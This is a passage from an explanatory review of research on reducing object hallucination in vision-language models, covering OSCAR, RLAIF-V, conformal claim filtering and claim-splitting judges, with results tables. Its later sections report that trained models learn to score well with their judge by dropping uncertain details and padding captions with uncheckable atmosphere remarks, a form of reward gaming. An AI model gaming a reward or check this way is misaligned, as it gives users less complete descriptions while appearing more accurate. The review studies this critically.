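3. Evaluation. Each new sentence gets two rewards, which the program adds together. For the step reward, the model sees the image and the sentence and has to say whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image. The reward is its probability of answering "No". For the final reward, the model finishes the description from that point, always taking the likeliest next word. If the finished text mentions an absent object, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is a quality score between 0 and 1 for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition.

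4. Backpropagation. The program passes the results back up the tree and updates Q for the earlier sentences.

OSCAR looks ahead to the finished description, so it can penalise a sentence for a hallucination it leads to. In the fruit shop example, with invented numbers, "The bananas lie in bunches" gets a step reward of 0.95. The finished description mentions only bananas and gets a final reward of 0.8 for quality, for a total of 1.75. "Other fruit fills the rest of the display" names no particular fruit and gets a step reward of 0.90, but the model then hallucinates apples, so the final reward is zero and the total stays at 0.90.

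The tree then provides two kinds of preference pairs. One kind pairs the best complete description with the worst. The other pairs each sentence on the best path with the worst alternative at that point, provided their Q values differ by at least 0.05. Each round produces 120,000 pairs for DPO, and the updated model builds the trees for the next round. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds.

The supervision comes only partly from the model itself. To decide whether a finished description mentions an absent object, the program looks up its nouns in COCO's ground-truth object labels, which come from human annotators. This lookup works much like CHAIR, one of OSCAR's main tests, so OSCAR trains the model on nearly the same criterion that CHAIR measures. AMBER is a more independent test because it has its own images and annotations.

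The step reward also differs from the self-check that motivated it. The model judges a whole sentence, which may mention several objects, and nobody has shown that it does this as well as it answers a question about a single object. The two rewards do not account for invented colours, positions or counts, and neither increases when a caption mentions more of what is in the image. The gate covers only COCO's 80 object categories.

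### What OSCAR achieved, and which part did the work

Hallucinations fell sharply after three rounds, most of all in the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions with a hallucinated object | 49.0% | 27.6% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| COCO mentions that are hallucinated | 14.3% | 8.2% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 31.2% | 17.2% | 30.3% | 8.0% |
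| AMBER objects that the description covers | 49.6% | 45.7% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| POPE F1 | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| MM-Vet (general tasks with images, out of 100) | 32.5 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 36.5 |

With OSCAR, both models mentioned fewer of the objects in the images, though this loss was small compared with the fall in hallucinations. Chen and colleagues say that OSCAR does not compromise descriptive richness, citing the 7B model's MM-Vet score, but their coverage figures suggest that it does.

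It is unclear why the 13B model gained so much more than the 7B model. Better checking doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 13B model started out barely ahead of the 7B model on POPE and behind it on AMBER's yes/no questions (67.9% correct, against 72.2%).

To find out what each component contributes, Chen and colleagues trained the 7B model for one round with some of them switched off.

| Step reward (self-check) | Final reward (COCO labels and quality) | Tree search | Captions with a hallucinated object |
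|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 49.0% |
| Yes | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 45.6% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 44.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 32.0% |

The third row matters most here because it leaves out the human labels. The model improved by 3.4 points when it learned only from its own verdicts, and by 5.0 points with the final reward alone. With both, it improved by 17 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains. Removing the self-check while keeping the labels therefore lowers the gain by 12 points.

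Adding the tree search alone lowered the figure from 46.7% to 45.6%. Chen and colleagues also credit the search with the drop from 46.7% to 32.0%, but those two rows differ in the final reward as well.

One result doesn't fit the ablation. A "self-rewarding" baseline that used the same hallucination-detection reward with a simpler search reached 38.4%, much better than the 46.7% for the step reward without tree search. If that baseline used no COCO labels, self-checking helps more than the ablation suggests. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could be due to chance because they ran only one round of training per setting.

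Selecting good descriptions may matter more than the preference training. After plain fine-tuning on 10,000 of OSCAR's preferred descriptions, 15.4% of the model's AMBER descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 17.2% after three rounds of DPO. Fine-tuning on the model's own unselected descriptions changed almost nothing. But OSCAR had used COCO's labels to help choose the preferred descriptions.

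### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

A model's verdicts can also be useful without training. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, use them to remove doubtful claims from a finished response and put a limit on how many false ones remain. They split the response into atomic claims, show the same model the image and one claim, and ask whether the claim is true. The score of a claim c is

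$$S(c) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The filter keeps claims that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, Atabuzzaman and colleagues use 400 images with responses whose claims are already labeled true or false. They choose the lowest threshold that makes the share of false claims among those kept small enough, with a margin for chance.

The procedure guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the expected share of false claims among those kept is at most 17%. The target was 10%, but the procedure tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and correcting for picking the best of so many adds 7 points. The limit applies to the average over responses, so a single response can be much worse. A response that loses all its claims counts as having no errors, so if a quarter of the responses end up empty, the guarantee allows an average of almost 23% false claims in the rest.

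It also assumes that new images and prompts come from the same distribution as the 400 and that the model does not change. "False" means false according to the labels, most of which came from GPT models. GPT-5.4 produced the labels for two of the three tasks, and one human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of 372. Random labelling mistakes make the filter stricter, but systematic ones could make it too lenient.

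For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO images, the average share of false claims after filtering was 5.4%, below the promised limit, and 25% of responses were left empty. An earlier method that scored claims with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image, left 57% empty. LLaVA's own verdicts separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for CLIP. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC was 0.70. Both models' scores are well below the 0.90 to 0.95 in Wang and Lai's experiments, perhaps because those tested only whether an object was present, whereas these claims also cover actions, attributes and atmosphere.

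LLaVA gave false claims an average score of 0.66, so a plain yes-or-no verdict would tend to accept them. For example, it gave 0.62 to the false claim that each of three baseball players was holding a bat. The calibrated threshold of 0.94 removed that claim, but also removed a true claim about a wine glass, which had scored 0.93. On the COCO test images, the filter removed 97% of LLaVA's false claims, but 59% of the claims it removed were true. For Qwen3-VL, which makes fewer false claims, 88% of the removed claims were true.

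The guarantee holds only for a fixed model, so it no longer applies after fine-tuning. A training loop like OSCAR's would need a new calibration after every round, with labels for the claims the updated model makes.

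## RLAIF-V: training on the answers to yes/no questions

OSCAR takes part of its reward from COCO's human labels. The older *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trained two models using only an open model's yes-or-no answers about single claims as feedback. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, although the training uses DPO. The paper was presented at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2025. Its models are long out of date, but two of its experiments are still relevant to whether checking is easier than describing. In one, the same judge assessed both separate claims and whole responses. In the other, a model judged itself.

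### From a description to a preference pair

In Yu and colleagues' running example, a model describing a photograph writes that a clock reads around 11:20. The pipeline has seven steps:

1. Sampling. The trained model writes several responses to the same image and prompt. Only the random seed differs between them.
2. Splitting. A language model extracts the facts from each response and writes each one as a separate sentence, such as "The clock reads around 11:20." It leaves out opinions and subjective remarks.
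3. Asking. The language model turns the sentence into a question, "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. Checking. The judge answers the question about the image. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected.
5. Scoring. Each response gets minus one point for every rejected claim.
6. Pairing. Two responses to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred response.
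7. Training. The model learns from the pairs by DPO, and the process starts again with the updated model.

For a response y with claims c₁ to c_m, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A claim that the judge narrowly rejects therefore costs as much as one it rejects with near certainty.

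Suppose the judge rejects 0, 2, 2 and 5 claims in four descriptions of the same image. The two descriptions with equal scores can't be paired with each other, which leaves five possible pairs. The pipeline keeps at most two of them, chosen at random. Because the score is biased towards short responses, the pipeline also drops pairs in which the preferred response is too short. In the remaining pairs, preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average.

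The language model that does the splitting is Llama 3 8B, which Yu and colleagues trained on examples from the larger Llama 3 70B. It works on text alone, so it can't add information about the image.

Training ran for four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. The model being trained wrote new responses in every round, while the judge stayed the same. Producing and checking the responses took most of the time. For the smaller of the two models, this took 48 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6 hours for the training itself.

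### Object HalBench

The main measure in these experiments is Object HalBench, which is derived from CHAIR. Yu and colleagues follow the version in *RLHF-V* (2023), an earlier project by several of the same researchers. This version uses eight differently worded prompts to request detailed descriptions of 300 photographs from COCO. ChatGPT then picks out the objects mentioned in each description, which should avoid some of the miscounts caused by CHAIR's word matching.

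*Image Tokens Matter* defines the two rates. The response-level rate is the number of responses with a hallucinated object divided by the number that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate corresponds to CHAIRi. A response that names no COCO object is excluded from the first rate, so a model gains nothing by writing only "A natural scene". Like CHAIR, neither rate measures omissions. Scoring covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object, according to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), so an invented tree, a wrong colour or a misread clock has no effect on the result.

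### One judge, asked in two ways

Yu and colleagues tested whether decomposition matters by training LLaVA-1.5-7B twice with the same judge, LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In one run, the judge answered questions about separate claims. In the other, it read the whole response and gave one point if every object was in the image, one if their attributes and positions were right, and one if the relations between them were right. With a second prompt, it also scored helpfulness on a similar scale.

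RLAIF-V also tested a smaller judge, OmniLMM-12B, and an existing dataset, VL-Feedback, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4V. People then assessed whether the preferred response in samples of the resulting pairs was at least as good as the other.

| Feedback for LLaVA-1.5-7B | People agree with the pair | Responses with a hallucinated object | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
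| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, separate claims | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, whole responses | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B, separate claims | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V, through VL-Feedback | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

Training on the judge's assessments of separate claims cut the share of responses with a hallucinated object by more than half, while training on its assessments of whole responses achieved almost nothing. The judge was the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how the researchers used it.

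The agreement figures need some care because a tie counts as agreement. If a share t of the pairs are ties, a judge that picks at random will agree with people on all of the ties and half of the rest, which comes to

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}$$

If a third of the pairs were ties, this would be 66.7%, the same as the figure for whole-response judging. So that judge may have done no better than chance, which would explain why its feedback was useless. The sample may also have been small, since 96.7%, 90.0% and 66.7% match 29, 27 and 20 pairs out of 30. With only 30 pairs, the gap between judging claims and judging whole responses would still be large, but the two claim judges would differ by just two pairs.

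The two scoring methods differ in more than the difficulty of the question. A description with one invented object and a description with five lose the same point on the three-point scale, but counting rejected claims gives them different scores. Some of the benefit of decomposition may therefore come from the finer scale, and some from leaving out the helpfulness score.

The GPT-4V row also does not show that a 34B open model is a better judge than GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues used VL-Feedback, the dataset behind another model, Silkie, without changing it. Another of their experiments shows that the choice of responses has a large effect by itself.

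OmniLMM-12B did worse as a judge than the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B, even though it answered more of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly (86.5% against 81.4%). A judge's score on a yes/no benchmark was therefore a poor guide here to how useful its verdicts would be for training. The claims in real responses may be more varied than the benchmark's questions.

### Whose responses, and how to add up the verdicts

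Sampling both responses from the trained model turned out to be important. Yu and colleagues took the prompts from *RLHF-V*'s dataset, in which people had corrected the hallucinations in model responses, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in three ways:

| Preference pairs | Responses with a hallucinated object | Mentions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from LLaVA, ranked by the judge | 10.1% | 4.7% |
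| As above, but with human-corrected text as the preferred response | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| *RLHF-V*'s original pairs | 28.5% | 12.3% |

The human-corrected text was more accurate than LLaVA's own responses, but training on it gave worse results. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial differences in style. If one response in each pair comes from a person and the other from a model, DPO can make the first more probable and the second less probable without the model learning anything about the image.

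*RLHF-V*'s original pairs were also a problem because none of the responses came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. More than two thirds came from the older models Muffin and LLaVA 1.0. Across eight types of question, neither model's scores for avoiding hallucination correlated with LLaVA-1.5's (correlations of −0.09 and −0.08), so correcting their mistakes may have addressed few of the mistakes LLaVA-1.5 makes.

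OmniLMM's scores resemble LLaVA-1.5's, with a correlation of 0.81. That may be why pairs built from OmniLMM's responses also reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5 and three other models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM. Eight question types are too few to be confident about this.

Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the verdicts. Scoring a response by the percentage of its claims that were rejected, instead of the number, lowered agreement with people from 96.7% to 83.3%. After training with the percentage, 27.1% of responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 13.3% with the number. A weakness of the percentage is that a model can offset one false claim by adding ten safe ones. Unlike the number, though, it gives some credit for true claims.

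### The main runs

Yu and colleagues then ran all four rounds for two models. LLaVA-1.5-7B learned from the verdicts of LLaVA-NeXT-34B, and OmniLMM-12B learned from its own. They used the version of OmniLMM that had not been trained on human corrections.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | LLaVA-1.5-7B after | Its 34B judge | OmniLMM-12B before | OmniLMM-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 19.4% | 4.5% |
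| Object HalBench, mentions that are hallucinated | 27.8% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| MHumanEval, responses with any hallucination | 67.1% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| MMStar, multiple-choice score | 33.3 | 35.4 | 51.6 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| RefoMB, overall wins against GPT-4V | 16.2% | 22.5% | 35.4% | 18.5% | 28.3% |

On MHumanEval, people check 146 responses for hallucinations of every kind. LLaVA's object hallucinations on Object HalBench fell by 81% in relative terms, but the share of its MHumanEval responses with any hallucination fell by only 34%, and almost half still contained something false.

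For RefoMB, GPT-4 compares a model's response with GPT-4V's, using a long written description of the image as a reference. GPT-4 rated the trained OmniLMM more trustworthy than GPT-4V in 58.1% of comparisons, but better overall in only 28.3%. The phrase "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness" in the paper's subtitle is fair as long as trustworthiness means saying few false things, though GPT-4V still gave more useful answers.

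DPO also leaves behind a scoring function, which Yu and colleagues used to choose among finished responses. A response scores highly if training has made its words more probable:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here T is the length of the response, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in DPO. When LLaVA wrote 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 10.5% to 6.8%. When OmniLMM chose from 16, its share stayed at 4.5%, but its rate on MHumanEval fell from 35.6% to 29.5%. Dividing by T is necessary because the score otherwise favors short responses. In a test with 64 responses from the original LLaVA-1.5, the highest-scoring responses without the division were 7.7 words shorter than an ordinary response, and with it they were 3.9 words longer.

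### How a model can pass its judge

After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated objects in 10.5% of its responses, compared with 12.6% for the 34B model that had judged it. The test used only 300 images, so this difference could be due to chance. But LLaVA also did better on MHumanEval, where people found hallucinations in 65 of its 146 responses and 78 of the judge's, so it at least matched the much larger model.

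This is possible because LLaVA learns from the judge's answers to questions, not from its descriptions of images. The 12.6% measures how often the judge goes wrong when it writes, and the judge is apparently better at answering questions. Individual verdicts can also be unreliable, since training only needs the better response to win more often than not.

The trained model can also stop mentioning things it is uncertain about, which requires no better perception. If the judge rejects "The clock reads around 11:20", the rejection doesn't give LLaVA the correct time. If another of its samples gives the right time, training can favour that one. If none does, the best response is one that doesn't mention the time.

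MMStar doesn't offer that option, because a model has to answer each of its 1,500 multiple-choice questions. LLaVA improved from 33.3 to 35.4, while the larger model that judged its claims scored 51.6. The yes-or-no verdicts transferred little of the judge's knowledge to LLaVA.

### Stronger judges and an equal one

Both judges in RLAIF-V were stronger than LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they supervised, so RLAIF-V is not an example of weak supervision, even though the judges are open models and one is fairly small. Before training, LLaVA hallucinated objects in 54.5% of its responses, compared with 12.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and 19.4% for OmniLMM-12B. Both judges also beat it on AMBER's yes/no questions and on MMStar. LLaVA's improvement is therefore what one would expect when a stronger model supervises a weaker one and is given questions it can answer reliably.

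OmniLMM's run is more informative about checking because the judge and the trained model started out identical. The splitter can't see images, and the feedback included no human labels, so the fall from 19.4% to 4.5% must come from information OmniLMM already had but wasn't using when it wrote descriptions. OmniLMM also hallucinated less after training on its own verdicts (2.9% of object mentions) than after training on *RLHF-V*'s human corrections (4.5%). These last two figures come from separate papers, so small differences in testing may contribute to the gap.

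In the later rounds, the trained OmniLMM presumably hallucinated less than the unchanged copy that judged it. But training barely changed how well OmniLMM answered questions about images, so the two still had about equally good perception. The copy was therefore not a weak judge in the sense that matters for weak-to-strong supervision, and RLAIF-V has no run in which the judge had worse perception than the model it supervised.

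### The score has no term for omissions

Suppose a response makes F false claims and T true ones, and the judge rejects a share a of the false claims and a share b of the true ones. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = -(aF + bT)$$

No term in this expression increases when the response mentions more of what is in the image. Adding a true claim lowers the expected score by b, or leaves it unchanged if the judge never rejects a true claim. If the judge rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, seven true details lower the expected score as much as one hallucination. A response that makes no claims gets the highest possible score, zero.

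Matching the lengths of the responses stops the model from simply writing less, but the model can still pad them with words that make no claims. The splitter discards opinions, so the model isn't penalized for remarks about the mood of a picture. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the trained LLaVA describes a yellow truck carrying people in red hats, says that the scene "gives off a lively and vibrant vibe", and ends by describing an overall atmosphere of fun and group activity. The judge would have had little to check in much of this description.

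Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured the effect by running the published RLAIF-V version of LLaVA on 500 COCO images:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | After RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that are hallucinated | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| Objects in the image that the caption mentions | 80.5% | 68.4% |
| Kinds of object named per caption | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Words per caption | 89.7 | 93.4 |

The captions became slightly longer and named about a third fewer kinds of object. An F1 score that combines false and missed objects rose from 76.9 to 78.7, which could be due to chance. The drop in objects named was much smaller on AMBER's images, where coverage fell from 51.8% to 50.0%.

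Lee then tested how much of the improvement the original LLaVA could match by stopping earlier. Lee raised the probability of ending the caption at every step until the captions covered about as many objects as RLAIF-V's. In these shorter captions, 7.7% of the mentions were hallucinated. So stopping early, which requires no training, accounts for 61% of the improvement on these images. It accounts for 58% on a second set of 500 COCO images and 20% on AMBER, where there was less coverage to lose.

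At equal coverage, RLAIF-V is still ahead by 4 to 5 percentage points on COCO, the largest remaining advantage among four published models that other researchers had trained from LLaVA-1.5 with preference pairs. So part of what the model learned is how to keep invented objects out of its captions.

Lee found more direct evidence of this by measuring how RLAIF-V's training changed the probability of each object word in the original model's captions. On average, hallucinated objects became about 1,000 times less likely and real ones about 15 times less likely. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee swapped in the wrong image, so the model was using the image to tell the two apart. The training also made the model less likely to mention real objects, although a change in writing style may explain some of the 15-fold drop.

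Making RLAIF-V write longer captions recovers few of the missing objects. When Lee made the captions continue past their usual end, they recovered only 2% of the lost coverage on COCO. Of the 93 additional object mentions, 6 named something new. For example, one caption had already mentioned the people and the cake at a wedding, and its continuation described the couple enjoying a lovely moment with their cake. Yet the original LLaVA's captions named 47% of the objects that RLAIF-V's left out, so the base model could evidently name many of them.

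The same caution appears in yes/no answers. On POPE's random version, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8% because the trained model said yes to only 33.5% of the questions, when yes is the right answer to half of them. Lee got nearly the same accuracy from the original model by making it say yes equally rarely. On AMBER, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.8%, perhaps because "no" is more often the right answer there.

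Researchers have since tried to fix this by rewarding coverage directly. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 with the help of human labels.

### Checking finished pairs in 2026

More recent work also uses the judge to check the preference pairs themselves. *Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) starts with 8,386 pairs from HSA-DPO, a project whose error labels trace back to GPT-4 and GPT-4V. In each pair, the preferred response is meant to be a corrected version of the other, but the correction can keep the error, add a new one or delete something true.

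Two small commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, checked each pair of responses against the image and a list of the known errors. They were instructed to approve a pair if the correction was clearly more faithful to the image, kept the essential content and added no important hallucination. A pair passed if either model approved it, and 93% did. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote most of the corrections that failed, and a third commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, approved 244 of the rewrites. This left 8,062 pairs.

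In a second version, the judges first read two worked examples of how to decide. They were stricter and initially approved 85% of the pairs. More rewrites then passed, for a total of 7,874 usable pairs.

Alqahtani and colleagues also changed the DPO loss so that serious errors would count for more:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta - \lambda \bar{S}\right]\right)$$

Δ is how much more the trained model favours the preferred response than the frozen copy does, measured in log-probabilities, and S̄ is the severity of the errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The more severe the errors, the larger Δ must be to reach the same loss. With the paper's settings (β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5), the effect is tiny. At the start of training, even the most severe error makes the gradient only about 2.5% larger.

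| Training for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucinated object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, objects covered | POPE adversarial F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 84.2% |
| All pairs, ordinary DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% | 83.9% |
| All pairs, HSA-DPO's own severity weighting | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 83.9% |
| Judged pairs with the new loss | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% | 83.9% |
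| Judged pairs with the new loss, stricter judges | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% | – |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the original pairs. On Object HalBench, the additional checking improved the result by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary DPO, or about five responses out of 300. On AMBER, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The version with stricter judges had the weakest result of the four versions on both benchmarks. Alqahtani and colleagues trained each version once and changed the data and the loss together, so these small differences are weak evidence about the value of checking pairs.

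The judges here were stronger than the trained model and assessed whole pairs instead of atomic claims. Coverage still fell in every version, even though the judges were instructed to reject corrections that lost essential content, but not those that were merely shorter.

All four versions also stayed far above the 10.5% that LLaVA reached with RLAIF-V, although they started from nearly the same point. The two teams' scoring may differ, since their mention-level rates for the untrained model are far apart (15.7% and 27.8%). But RLAIF-V also built each round's pairs from responses that the current model had just written, an advantage that better judges can't give a fixed dataset.

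## The same judge given whole descriptions and separate claims

In RLAIF-V, people agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs when the judge had checked separate claims and 66.7% when it had scored whole responses, but the two runs used different scoring scales. Later studies compared the two methods more directly, most of them without training a model to describe images. Splitting responses into claims usually helped, but by much less than in RLAIF-V, and in some set-ups it made the same judge worse.

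### FaithScore, an early version of the method

Jing and colleagues set out the procedure for vision-language models in 2023. Their measure, FaithScore, has three steps:

1. Recognising. ChatGPT cuts an answer at its punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. "The image features a white bird" is descriptive. "Which is likely a swan" is analytical, so nobody checks it.
2. Splitting. ChatGPT breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts.
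3. Checking. A vision-language model looks at the image and one fact, and answers yes or no.

The score is the share of facts that the model in the third step accepts.

To test the measure, three people corrected the facts ChatGPT had extracted from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and marked each fact as true or hallucinated. The best verifier, LLaVA-1.5, matched their labels on 85.1% of 1,380 facts, and the original LLaVA on 67.2%. People gave the answers an average faithfulness of about 0.77. If that is the share of true facts, marking every fact as true would match about 77% of the labels, which is better than the original LLaVA and only 8 points below LLaVA-1.5.

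FaithScore correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of whole answers, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR and 0.20 for a score based on CLIP. But the human ratings were on a five-point scale calculated from the share of facts that annotators had marked as hallucinated, which favors a measure that counts facts. Jing and colleagues also didn't ask LLaVA-1.5 to score whole answers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from splitting answers into claims.

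When people corrected ChatGPT's splitting errors, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 0.319 to 0.323 for OFA-EM, the least accurate of the three verifiers in this comparison. Better splitting apparently helps little unless the verifier is accurate enough to make use of it.

### Scoring a caption with and without a list of claims

Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VISEXMEM*, tested three models, without any extra training, on scoring how well a text matched an image. Two were small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and the third was OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model was given two prompts. With the whole-caption prompt, it gave a single score. With the other, it listed the atomic claims in the text, marked the evidence for each with boxes on the image, scored and explained each claim, and then gave an overall score.

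They used eight existing benchmarks and a new one, AGITA-Bench, in which people rated 600 image-text pairs. In most of the benchmarks, the text is a prompt and the image comes from an image generator, so the mistakes are in the image. The judge's task is still much the same. In each cell of the table, the first number is for scoring the whole caption and the second is for scoring with a list of claims. The row without Winoground is calculated from the published results.

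| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (match two images to two captions with the same words in a different order) | 28.2 → 49.0 | 40.4 → 41.2 | 58.5 → 80.0 |
| CountBench (pick the caption with the right number) | 36.6 → 44.2 | 25.5 → 35.0 | 87.6 → 85.1 |
| Average of the eight benchmarks | 55.3 → 60.3 | 51.0 → 56.1 | 74.0 → 77.6 |
| Average without Winoground | 59.2 → 61.9 | 52.5 → 58.2 | 76.2 → 77.3 |
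| AGITA-Bench (correlation with human ratings, times 100) | 42.7 → 43.9 | 45.4 → 46.6 | 62.4 → 66.7 |

The list of claims raised the score in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and existing benchmark. Without Winoground, GPT-5.6 Sol's average gain shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.1. A list is likely to help on Winoground because the judge has to work out who does what to whom, and both captions give the same quick overall impression.

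The judge read the full caption under both prompts, and it gave the overall score itself instead of having a formula combine its verdicts. So the experiment tests whether a judge does better when it works through a list before deciding. The judge also wrote much more text with the list, and some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on all nine benchmarks cost about $150 with the whole-caption prompt and $650 with the list.

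Ties could explain another part. The whole-caption prompt describes only a few broad score bands, so a judge may often give two captions the same score, which Winoground counts as a failure. Qwen3.5-9B's results on another benchmark, CulturalFrames, point to this problem. With whole-caption scoring, it ordered only 15.2% of image pairs correctly, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With the list, it ordered 51.4% correctly, but the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The judge seems to have produced finer scores without becoming better at judging. Ties don't explain all the results, though, because the 4B model's pairwise accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 56.7% to 49.4%.

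AGITA-Bench provides little evidence that splitting helps most with long texts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, splitting raised the correlation by 4.8 points on easy texts, 6.1 on medium ones and 1.9 on hard ones. Among the image-generation prompts, the hard ones have the most claims, almost 16 on average, against fewer than 9 for medium ones. Each level has only 200 pairs, so the differences between levels could be due to chance.

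### Judging facts together or one at a time

A training method like RLAIF-V goes further than Roy and colleagues' prompt, because its judge sees each claim without the rest of the description. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, tested this step separately. They used SNLI-VE, a dataset of photographs paired with short statements. The judge has to decide whether the image supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, judged 17,901 statements in four ways:

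- They judged the whole statement. The best result was 75.4%.
- They saw a list of atomic facts, written by another model, and judged them together as parts of one statement (75.7%).
- They split the statement themselves and judged it in the same response (76.5%).
- They judged each fact in a separate call, and a fixed rule combined the verdicts.

The last method corrected 468 of the mistakes made when judging whole statements but got 644 statements wrong that had been judged correctly as wholes, a net loss of 176, or about one percentage point. Almost two thirds of the statements contain only one fact, so there was nothing to split. If the loss falls entirely on the other 36%, it is about 2.7 points there.

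The small gains from the two middle methods are weak evidence that splitting helps. Vethiappan and colleagues report the best combination of model and prompt for each method, so the figures may come from different judges. Prompt wording also mattered more than the method. When the prompt asked for the visible evidence first, InternVL3's accuracy on whole statements fell from 75.2% to 72.3%, while Qwen3-VL's accuracy on lists of facts rose from 71.6% to 74.5%.

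The methods fail on different statements. Judging the whole statement and judging the list were almost equally accurate, but they gave different verdicts on 2,367 statements. Vethiappan and colleagues collected twelve verdicts per statement, using both models, two prompts and every method except separate calls. A majority vote reached 76.9% accuracy. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples to predict the answer from the pattern of verdicts, reached 80.3%. Much of its gain came from recognising more of the statements that the image leaves open, so it may partly be correcting a general tendency to give that answer too rarely.

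In *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested the same judge on the same errors in whole captions and in separate claims, and it did better with separate claims. They made each error by changing one element of a true caption, such as "sofa" to "chair". To pass the whole-caption test, the judge had to score the true caption above every altered version. To pass the split test, it had to score "There is a sofa in the image" above "There is a chair in the image", and do the same for every other element.

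Models did better on the split test in 17 of 21 combinations of model and caption type, by 0.8 to 17.6 points, even though it is much harder to pass by chance. For a caption with five elements, random scores would put the true caption first one time in six, but would get all five separate pairs right only one time in 32.

These judges were mostly small models that score how well a text matches an image without generating text, so the result may not carry over to models that answer questions. But the design may explain why separate claims worked here and not in SNLI-VE. Gandhi and colleagues' claims came from human annotations and named their objects clearly. The judge also compared two versions of each claim, so a general tendency to score claims too low would cancel out, whereas in SNLI-VE the judge had to decide on every fact without such a comparison.

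One exception, CE-CLIP, did better on whole captions than on separate claims for all three caption types, by up to 20.3 points. Its developers had trained it to tell true captions from slightly altered ones. A judge's past training can therefore matter more than any general advantage of judging claims separately.

### Splitting did not consistently favour weaker judges

If splitting made up for poor perception, weaker judges should gain the most from it. Roy and colleagues' results are mixed. On the eight existing benchmarks, the two small models gained about 5 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 3.6. On AGITA-Bench, the small models gained only 1.2 points each, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.3. On AGITA-Bench's medium texts, the list lowered the small models' scores by 2.2 and 2.7 points.

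The first pattern may occur because a strong judge has less room to improve. On CountBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 87.6 without a list. The second pattern may occur because a list of unreliable verdicts is a poor basis for an overall score. When the models scored AGITA-Bench's separate claims, the correlation with human judgments was about 0.37 for both small models and 0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

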